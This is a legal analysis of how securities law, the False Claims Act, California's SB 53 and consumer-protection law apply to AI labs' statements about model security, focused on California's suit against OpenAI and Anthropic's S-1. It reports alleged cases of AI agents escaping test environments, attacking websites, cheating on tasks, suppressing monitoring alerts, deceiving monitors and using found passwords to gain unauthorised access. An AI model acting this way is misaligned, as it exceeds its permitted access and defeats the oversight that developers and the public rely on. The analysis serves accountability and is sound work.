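| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges | Specific enough to be false? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed the public models' protections during experiments | "Appropriate" is vague, but "throughout" is less so |
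| It monitored its models robustly | It missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks | Only if monitoring was absent or had clear gaps |
| It ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It learned of the attack from the victim | "Strict" is vague, but "constant" can be checked |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | It knew that the environment was flawed | Yes, if OpenAI stated this as a present fact |
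| Its own safety framework called for continuous monitoring | It had not put that monitoring in place | Yes, if OpenAI presented it as existing practice |

The claim about containment seems the most promising for the state, because whether an environment contained a model is a factual question, and in July OpenAI's did not. But the state still has to show that the statement was misleading when OpenAI made it. A company that tested its environment carefully and was then surprised by a more capable model made a poor prediction, but not necessarily a deceptive statement. Judge Engelmayer repeatedly faulted the SEC for using hindsight to judge earlier statements. The alleged incidents in May and June therefore matter a great deal, because an assurance that OpenAI repeated after learning of them would be much harder to defend.

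OpenAI heard about the attack from Hugging Face, which is strong evidence that its monitoring failed. That does not prove its claims of constant oversight were false, because a company can watch its systems constantly and still miss something. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different situations. If staff ignored an alarm, monitoring existed and the problem was their response. If OpenAI was not monitoring those experiments at all, a claim of constant oversight was untrue.

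OpenAI also has a reasonable explanation for removing some protections during experiments. To measure how dangerous a model could be, researchers often need to test it without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Readers of a general assurance about safeguards might not know this, and the assurance may have been a half-truth if OpenAI did not tell them. However, OpenAI could answer that it meant isolation to be the safeguard for experiments.

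The framework in the last row is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring the framework called for. Compliance with a framework that commits a company to a particular kind of monitoring is easier to check than compliance with the NIST framework that SolarWinds claimed to follow, although planning to monitor is different from claiming to have done so.

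Some of the state's evidence does not contradict the assurances. Boone quotes Bonta's charge that OpenAI has developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. A lab that says it tests models safely is not claiming that they behave well, since finding out how they misbehave is a large part of why it tests them.

OpenAI might also argue that a safety framework or a research report contributes to public debate and so receives stronger First Amendment protection than advertising. The California Supreme Court narrowly rejected a similar defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Marc Kasky had sued Nike under the UCL over press releases and letters defending conditions at the factories that made its shoes. The court held that when a company makes factual claims about its own operations to sell its products, those claims can be commercial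 speech even if they are not in an advertisement. On that reasoning, California can probably challenge OpenAI's description of its own monitoring, but not its general views on AI risk.

### Eighty incidents and twenty-seven

OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the losses of control that it reported to the state, a gap that a judge may understand more easily than any dispute about the word "robust". Silence alone is not usually deceptive, so much depends on how OpenAI presented the 27 incidents it disclosed publicly. It may have misled nobody if it described them as examples, but if it let readers think the list was complete, the list was a half-truth, much like the risk warnings that led to the SEC's settlement with Unisys.

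The two numbers may also measure different things. A company answering a subpoena has reason to count broadly, and might include an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and did no harm. OpenAI may also have found some incidents only after publishing its list. The state says it cannot tell what explains the difference because OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents.

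Bonta served his subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. By the state's account, OpenAI had by then handed over only public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state went to court with little of the internal evidence that the SEC had against SolarWinds or Markus had against Aerojet. It can now demand such documents through the lawsuit. Vinyas calls the alleged stonewalling "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI was publicly stressing transparency in the same period. Seven weeks is short for a dispute over a broad subpoena, though, and only one side has described the dispute in detail.

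### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand and address models that act against its instructions. He said it had published detailed technical reports, including independent ones, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. He added that OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with Bonta's office. According to Xinhua, the new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. OpenAI also said the July incident had not affected customer data or the operation of its products.

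The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit. The nonprofits' suit also describes unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. Similar problems at other labs could help OpenAI against the nuisance and unfairness claims, where a judge may ask what precautions were reasonable. They would not help much against the deception claim, since a false assurance is still false even if competitors have the same weakness.

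OpenAI can also fairly point out that the state is using its openness against it. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He would have had less to quote if OpenAI had looked less closely or published less.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California civil cases generally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's formal response is not due before mid-December 2026. OpenAI may well begin by filing a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss.

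### SB 53

California also has a law written for companies like OpenAI. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

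The framework must describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or transfer them without authorization. It must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for either, so a lab with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately. The lab may also redact details whose publication would endanger its security.

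SB 53 supports these duties by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The state does not have to prove scienter, but the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

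Suppose a lab states in its framework that only 20 employees can copy the weights of its newest model, when 300 can. If its security chief relied on an access list that an engineer had falsified, the exception would probably apply. If the chief believed the figure but never checked the list, the statement may have been in good faith, but it is hard to call it reasonable. A false claim about how the lab protects customers' conversations would normally fall outside the ban, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

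Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. That maximum is no more than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalties.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer who guards model weights would arguably qualify for protection, since the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. But unlike a relator under the FCA, the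 engineer could not sue on the government's behalf or receive a share of the penalty.

The complaint against OpenAI does not appear to rely on SB 53. Its title page cites only the UCL and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, the penalties it seeks come from the UCL, and Vinyas's list of the claims does not include SB 53. This is a little surprising, because a lab that failed to set up the monitoring its own framework called for may well have violated SB 53.

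Bonta may have used the older laws partly because his main aim seems to be a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. The UCL also covers assurances from before January 2026 and has no exception for good faith. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents to the state might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face either, since a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Bonta could still try to add a claim under SB 53 as the evidence comes in.

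### The Midas Project's allegation

A February 2026 dispute illustrates how hard it can be to hold a lab to a framework it wrote itself. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), its framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

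OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and it had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. No court has ruled on the dispute.

The good-faith exception might not settle such a dispute, because it covers statements and not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a judge read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI could have broken that duty even if it sincerely believed its own interpretation. But if the judge found the wording ambiguous, OpenAI would have a good argument against a penalty for choosing one of two plausible readings.

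Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that a company defeats the purpose of SB 53 if it writes an ambiguous framework and then exploits the ambiguity. This is a fair criticism of the law's design, whatever OpenAI intended. A lab that commits to a precise safeguard can be caught if it doesn't have that safeguard in place, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vaguer wording, much as one would after the SolarWinds ruling on puffery.

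Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments she agreed with the legislature, the Act closely follows SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, to oversee AI developers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

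## AI labs as federal contractors and securities issuers

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws written for AI developers, but federal securities law and the FCA already cover some of what a lab says about its security.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a registration statement (S-1) with the SEC on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. The cover of *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy, so investors are relying on Anthropic for the accuracy of any claims about security in it.

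The filing discloses that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

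Anthropic also warned that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code, so a model that acted against its developers' intentions could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's own systems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, which Anthropic says may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

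*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. The filing also says that outsiders have tried to copy the models by other means, such as asking them large numbers of questions and learning from the answers. Anthropic concedes that its export control compliance measures have not always worked and that it has reported some of its own violations.

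Unlike SolarWinds' web page, none of these warnings claims that a particular protection is in place. They resemble SolarWinds' risk factors, which Judge Engelmayer thought warned investors clearly enough. Anthropic's wording also avoids the mistake the SEC alleged against Unisys, because "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" discloses that the risk has already materialized. But if Anthropic knew that a thief had already copied the weights, describing them only as a target would be a much more serious half-truth.

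Anthropic's S-1 makes few firm commitments on safety, which leaves investors with less to sue over. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also warns in the filing that model capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and apply safety measures. Mills calls the document unusually candid, whereas Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

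### Liability without intent

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a registered offering sue over the registration statement. They must show that it misstated a material fact or omitted one that was legally required or needed to keep the document from being misleading. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the liability of the company that issued the shares "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

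Suppose Tarn goes public at $20 a share, and its registration statement repeats the claim that it uses multi-factor authentication everywhere. This time its managers believe the claim, because an engineer has wrongly told them that the servers are now covered. A newspaper reveals the truth and the shares fall to $14. A buyer who paid $20 and sues at that point can claim $6 a share. If Tarn proves that $2 of the fall came from a general drop in software shares, the buyer gets $4. Someone who paid $25 on the stock market can't claim more than the person who paid $20, because the law counts the purchase price only up to the offering price. Under Rule 10b-5, both would probably lose, since Tarn's managers lacked scienter.

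Section 11 also makes directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) liable, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Anthropic's underwriters included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The defence gives banks a reason to ask for evidence before a company describes its security, though they are more likely to question managers and read documents than to test who can copy the weights.

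The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, and the company priced the shares at $83 the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed two days later with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. If the S-1 contained a material misstatement, each dollar the shares fell below $83 as a result could cost the company up to about $1.1 billion, far more than any cybersecurity settlement under the FCA.

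Under Section 11, courts judge the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect in November. The press coverage in October described an earlier version, which Anthropic could still amend. A weakness that first appeared in December cannot make the registration statement false. Anthropic's later statements to investors fall under Rule 10b-5, and as a listed company it must now also follow the SEC's rules on disclosing cyber incidents.

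Buyers suing under Section 11 also have to show that their shares came from the registered offering. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), where a company's registered and unregistered shares had begun trading together. Anthropic sold some shares privately at the same time as its public offering, and Section 11 does not protect those private buyers. Once early investors and employees start selling unregistered shares on the market, people who buy Anthropic shares there may be unable to prove which kind they got. The SEC cannot sue under Section 11, but it can use the parts of Section 17(a) that require only negligence.

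### Opinions and predictions

Much of what a lab says about its security is opinion, such as a judgement that a risk is low or a safeguard adequate. The leading case on opinions under Section 11 is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

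An opinion can still lead to liability in other ways. If Tarn writes "we believe our login security is adequate" and its managers don't believe that, it has misstated their belief. If it writes that security is adequate "because every login requires a code" when some logins don't, it has made a false factual claim. The opinion can also mislead if Tarn omits that it has never tested its logins, or that an auditor has just told it they are unsafe, because a reasonable investor assumes that a company has some proper basis for its opinions.

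The Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that weighs against their stated opinions. For example, a company's opinion that a practice is legal is not misleading just because the company omits one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved the practice. Similarly, whether omitting an engineer's warning makes an opinion about security misleading will depend on who gave the warning, what they knew and how the company responded.

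Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight is partly a factual claim about an investigation. The statement would be false if the investigators had found such evidence, even if the executives who signed the S-1 did not know about it. If the investigators had looked at very few records, the statement might be literally true but misleading under *Omnicare*. Nothing public suggests that either happened.

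Companies have less legal protection for predictions they make in an initial public offering than for later ones. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It protects a company if the statement came with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove the company knew the statement was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of forecasts for investors to judge it by, and has a strong reason to exaggerate.

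The safe harbour would not cover a promise in an S-1 to move a lab's weights to isolated computers by June 2027, but it could cover the same promise in the lab's first annual report. Even without the safe harbour, an investor would not win just because the lab missed the date. Courts would still consider whether the document warned of possible delay, and the promise would not have been false when made if the company honestly planned to keep it.

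### An inadequate report that may be true

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2026. In the report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

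METR seriously criticized Anthropic's evidence but did not accuse the company of lying. It thought the conclusion was probably right but the case for it was weak. Under *Omnicare*, an investor would have to show that Anthropic did not believe the risk was low, gave a false fact in support, or misled readers about the basis for its belief. A company that openly sets out a weak argument does not mislead anyone about how weak it is, because outside experts can read the argument and reject it, as METR largely did.

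One of METR's observations comes closer to a legal problem. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A report that describes successful monitoring and omits the failures can be a half-truth. But a lab may have good reasons to withhold examples, since they could show an attacker or a future model how to avoid detection. Whether the omission was misleading would depend largely on whether Anthropic made clear in the public version that it had left things out, and on whether the omitted examples would have changed a reasonable reader's view of the risk.

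Section 11 would not cover the risk report unless the report became part of the registration statement. Rule 10b-5 could cover it, for the same reason it covered SolarWinds' web page, but the SEC or an investor would have to prove scienter. Giving METR access to the withheld examples would make it harder to argue that Anthropic was trying to hide them.

### Other labs and their parent companies

Investors in the other large labs can rely on different documents. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been a listed company for years, as have Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has filed its own registration statement. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, but it is still subject to Rule 10b-5 as a private company.

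A parent company's size can make a false statement about its lab harder to challenge. If Google DeepMind misdescribed who could copy the weights of its newest model, Alphabet could argue that the error was immaterial to investors in a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic would find that argument much harder to make, because its models are its business. Section 11 also applies when a listed company makes a new registered offering of shares or bonds. The offering documents often incorporate the annual report, so the company can be liable for a false description of security in that report even if it did not intend to mislead investors.

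### What the labs sell to the government

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. That August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for the federal government, announced that agencies could buy a year of access to ChatGPT or Claude for $1.

The $1 price shows how much an FCA recovery depends on the size of the payment. If a lab got such a deal by lying about its security, the government's loss on the price would be at most $1, or $3 after trebling. The penalty for the false claim would be at least $14,308, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A theft of government data might cause greater losses, but the government would have to prove that the lie caused them.

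The FCA applies to both ordinary defence contracts and "other transaction" agreements, but their security terms differ. DFARS 252.204-7012, the clause in the Aerojet and Georgia Tech cases, appears in ordinary defence contracts. "Other transaction" agreements are largely outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the clause binds a lab only if the parties agree to include it. The Pentagon described its 2025 deal with OpenAI as an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype.

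Civilian agencies usually need a cloud service to have FedRAMP approval, and they often get a lab's models through a larger company's approved cloud, such as Amazon's. Amazon then bills the agency and is responsible for the cloud's security. The lab could still be liable, like any subcontractor, if it gave Amazon a false assurance that caused Amazon to submit a false claim.

The GSA also proposed a contract clause for AI in March 2026. Among other things, the draft would have barred contractors from training their models on government data and required them to report security incidents. It drew many objections, and the GSA does not appear to have put it into general use. If the GSA did so, a contractor that billed an agency while secretly training on the agency's data would breach an express contract term, which would make an FCA case much easier to bring.

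Anthropic's position as a federal contractor changed sharply in 2026, after it refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". By June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

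A lab that loses its federal customers can still be sued over old invoices, since a relator generally has six years to sue. But a lab that sends no new invoices makes no new claims for payment, so the FCA does not apply to false statements it later publishes about its security, however dangerous they are.

### When a risk report becomes part of a claim

A risk report on a lab's website is not a request for money, so it is not a claim under the FCA. The Act also covers false statements material to a false claim, but this still requires a claim.

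Suppose 300 employees can copy a lab's newest weights, but the lab reports only 20. The Pentagon asks companies bidding to supply an AI model how they protect their weights, and the lab attaches the report to its bid. If the lab knows the figure is false and wins the contract because of it, every invoice under the contract may be false under the fraudulent inducement theory that Markus used against Aerojet. The invoices could also be false if the contract requires the lab to maintain the protections described in the report, because the lab would be billing while breaking an express promise.

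A case is harder to bring if the report is merely public when the agency buys. The government would have to show that the report mattered to the decision, and perhaps that someone involved had read it. One of Anthropic's earlier risk reports includes an assessment of Claude Gov, a version of its models for government use. An agency deciding whether to buy that version would have good reason to read the assessment, but this alone does not show that any agency relied on it.

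The report would also need to contain a statement that could be false. In 2025, Anthropic published an account of its ASL-3 protections, measures meant to make its models harder to misuse and to protect the weights from theft. The company's policy at the time set the goal of being "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights, including organised criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. A court might well treat "highly protected" as puffery but treat a claim to use a particular control as a statement of fact.

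Materiality may be the greatest obstacle. An agency that buys a chatbot to summarise documents cares about the security of those documents, and may not mind much if someone steals the model. The Pentagon has more reason to care, because a rival state that copied the weights would have the same model that American forces use. But unless the contract expressly requires the lab to protect the weights, the lab can argue that the agency received the working model it paid for, much as Aerojet argued about its engines.

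### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then amend its contract rules to make AI contractors follow the framework. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

The requirements will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains. A lab and the cloud company that runs its model could therefore both be covered. The Pentagon has to weigh the benefits of each new requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so it has considerable room to require less. Freshfields compares the section to the earlier contract clauses and CMMC, and expects that some companies will again accept the terms without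 doing the work needed to comply.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only a plan with timelines and a progress report to Congress, which was due in June 2026, according to Mondaq. A companion provision, Section 1512, gave the Pentagon 180 days, or until mid-June, to adopt a policy for its own AI security, and until 31 August to report on threats and security measures, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

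By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the Section 1513 framework or amended its contract rules. Section 1513 therefore does not yet add anything to what a relator can prove. Once the rules exist, a lab that bills the Pentagon while knowingly failing to meet them could face the same kind of case as MORSECORP. If the rules covered model weights, the lab could no longer argue that its contract never required it to protect them, although it could still dispute materiality.

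### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

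The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force met with all six companies. None of this creates a penalty for missing a deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

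A company that lies to officials about what it has done under the accord may still commit a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The law applies even if the speaker was not under oath, was not asking for money, and was not legally required to make the statement.

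A defendant might argue that a voluntary accord is outside any agency's "jurisdiction" because the task force has no power to order a lab to do anything. But in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a case about false reports to the FBI and Secret Service, the Supreme Court held that the section covers matters within an agency's official, authorised functions, even if the agency has no power to make binding decisions about them. A task force that collects safety information on the president's instructions probably meets that test, but no court seems to have applied it to an accord of this kind.

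Suppose a lab tells the task force in January that its auditor has checked who can copy its weights, but the auditor has not started work. This looks like a straightforward violation if the person making the statement knows that it is untrue and that lying to officials is illegal. If the lab had instead promised in December to hire an auditor and then failed to, the promise would be a false statement only if the lab never meant to keep it.

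Silence is harder to prosecute than a false statement. The section also covers concealment, but the federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) that prosecutors must identify a legal duty to disclose. A voluntary accord may well not create that duty, so a lab could probably omit an embarrassing incident from its account unless officials asked about it or the omission made another of the lab's statements to them false.

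Existing law may also not fully cover lies to the new safety auditors. An SEC rule forbids a listed company's directors and officers from misleading the accountants who audit its financial statements, but the rule does not cover safety auditors. If a lab lied to its safety auditor expecting the auditor to repeat the lie to officials, prosecutors could argue that the lab had caused a false statement to the government. If the auditor reported only to the lab's board, Section 1001 would probably not apply. The lab could still face a securities or consumer-protection case if it then told the public that it had passed the audit.

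### Which law covers which statement

The table covers the main statements a lab might make about its security. All of these laws except California's Unfair Competition Law require the false statement to be material.

| Statement | Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim in a registration statement | Section 11 | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | A false or misleading statement; no intent needed against the issuer |
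| Opinion in a registration statement | Section 11, as read in *Omnicare* | The same buyers | The company did not believe it, supported it with a false fact, or misled readers about its basis |
| Later report to investors, or a public page they may rely on | Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | Falsity, scienter and a link to a securities transaction; investors must also prove reliance and loss |
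| Statement used to sell shares, including private ones | Section 17(a) | The SEC | Falsity, and at least negligence under two of its three parts |
| Bid, invoice or security score given to an agency | FCA | The Justice Department or a relator | A false claim and scienter |
| Risk report that is only published | SB 53, if it concerns catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Falsity; a statement that was reasonable and in good faith is exempt |
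| Assurance to customers or the public | Unfair Competition Law | California's attorney general, or private parties who lost money or property | The statement was likely to deceive; private parties usually also need reliance |
| Statement to officials under the White House accord | 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Federal prosecutors | A knowing and willful falsehood within federal jurisdiction, beyond a reasonable doubt |

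## What the cases share and whether liability makes self-reports truthful

A law against false statements makes companies honest only if their managers expect that someone could catch a lie, prove it, and impose a penalty larger than what the company gained from it. The table compares six of the cases on those points. No court has found any of the six organisations liable, and only MORSECORP admitted the facts about its statement.

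| Case and outcome | Statement in dispute | Who exposed the problem | Evidence inside the organisation | Payment compared with gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet; settled during trial | Ten controls "in place and compliant" | Its former security director | An audit that found five, and emails acknowledging it | About a quarter of the alleged cost of compliance |
| MORSECORP; settled, facts admitted | A score of 104 | A whistleblower | A consultant's report of minus 142 | Twice the restitution; savings not public |
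| Georgia Tech; settled, liability denied | A score of 98 | Two members of its cybersecurity team | An email warning that invoices could be false claims | About 2.8% of the contract payments |
| LOGZONE; settled without admission | A score of 110 | Government assessors | None made public | About 74% of the contract payments |
| SolarWinds; SEC dropped its case | Staff got only the access they needed | Investigators, after a customer found the attack | Slides and emails about weak access controls | Nothing to the SEC; insurers paid shareholders $26M |
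| OpenAI; pending | Its test environments could contain its models | The company its agents attacked | Mostly undisclosed so far | Not yet known |

All six disputes concern statements that someone with access to the systems could check, although no judge has yet considered OpenAI's words. Claims over vaguer statements failed. SolarWinds' podcasts dropped out of the SEC's case, and Marriott's investors lost. But the three contractors with scores gave a precise number only because the Pentagon required it. SolarWinds chose to publish a detailed page, and spent two years in court with the SEC partly because of it.

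As far as the public record shows, nobody who relied on these statements found the problem by reading them. Insiders exposed some of the cases, government assessors exposed LOGZONE's by reviewing its security, and the other two came to light after an attack. A contracting officer who looks up a false score of 104 has no way to tell it from an accurate one.

In four of the six cases, the organisation allegedly had a written record of the truth before anyone sued. This may reflect which cases lawyers bring more than how companies lie. A company that never commissioned an audit and discussed its weaknesses only by phone would leave a relator with little evidence of scienter, so it would be less likely to appear in this table. The table also omits companies that nobody caught, so it can't show how likely a lie is to come to light.

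The cases are least informative about what the companies gained. Only Aerojet has a public estimate of the cost of compliance, which comes from Markus. LOGZONE paid about 26 times as large a share of its contract payments as Georgia Tech did, so a manager deciding whether to lie would struggle to predict the penalty.

### A simple model of the choice

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats breaking the law as a gamble. Suppose an offender has income *Y*, including the proceeds of the offence, and faces a penalty *f* with probability *p*. The offender's expected utility is *pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)*, where *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. If the offender cares only about the average result in money, this simplifies to *Y − pf*, so a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million deters as much as a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million.

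A company has at least three choices about its security. Let *C* be the cost of securing its systems, minus the losses from attacks it expects that to prevent. Let *B* be the extra profit it makes if customers believe its systems are secure, *p* the chance that someone catches a lie and makes the company pay, and *F* the penalty.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Secure the systems and say so | *B − C* |
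| Leave them insecure and claim they are secure | *B − pF* |
| Leave them insecure and stay silent | 0 |

Lying is the best of the three choices only when *pF* is smaller than both *C* and *B*. A liar saves *C* and gains *B*, but a silent company also saves *C*, and an honest company with good security also gains *B*. Comparing *pF* with the sum of *C* and *B* shows only whether lying is better than paying for security and telling nobody.

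Suppose Tarn would have to spend $4 million to secure its systems and would make $6 million from customers who trust its security. If it lies about its security instead, it has a 20 percent chance of having to pay a $5 million penalty. These figures are invented, but the penalty is close to MORSECORP's settlement. Tarn makes $2 million if it secures its systems, nothing if it stays silent, and $5 million on average if it lies, because the expected penalty is only $1 million. With the other figures unchanged, security would be more profitable than lying only if the penalty exceeded $20 million or the chance of paying it exceeded 80 percent.

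Triple damages partly make up for the contractors who lie and never pay. If the government's loss equals what a contractor saved by not complying, and one in three liars pays, triple damages make lying cost as much on average as complying. The Justice Department usually settles for double the loss, which is enough only if at least half of liars pay. Aero Turbine and Gallant paid 1.5 times the loss, which would be enough only if at least two-thirds did. However, a discount for companies that report themselves may also expose more lies.

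### When a higher penalty produces silence

For Tarn, security is worth more than it costs, so a large enough penalty makes it invest. For an AI lab, security may cost more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that protecting its weights from a determined foreign state would cost a lab $2 billion, while customers' trust in that protection would bring in only $1 billion, because most customers care more about how well the model works. Having to disclose its weaknesses would lose the lab $1.5 billion in business, and the chance of having to pay for a lie is 10 percent. The table gives the lab's average payoff in billions of dollars.

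| Choice | $1bn penalty | $15bn penalty | $15bn penalty, disclosure compulsory | $25bn penalty, disclosure compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights and say so | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
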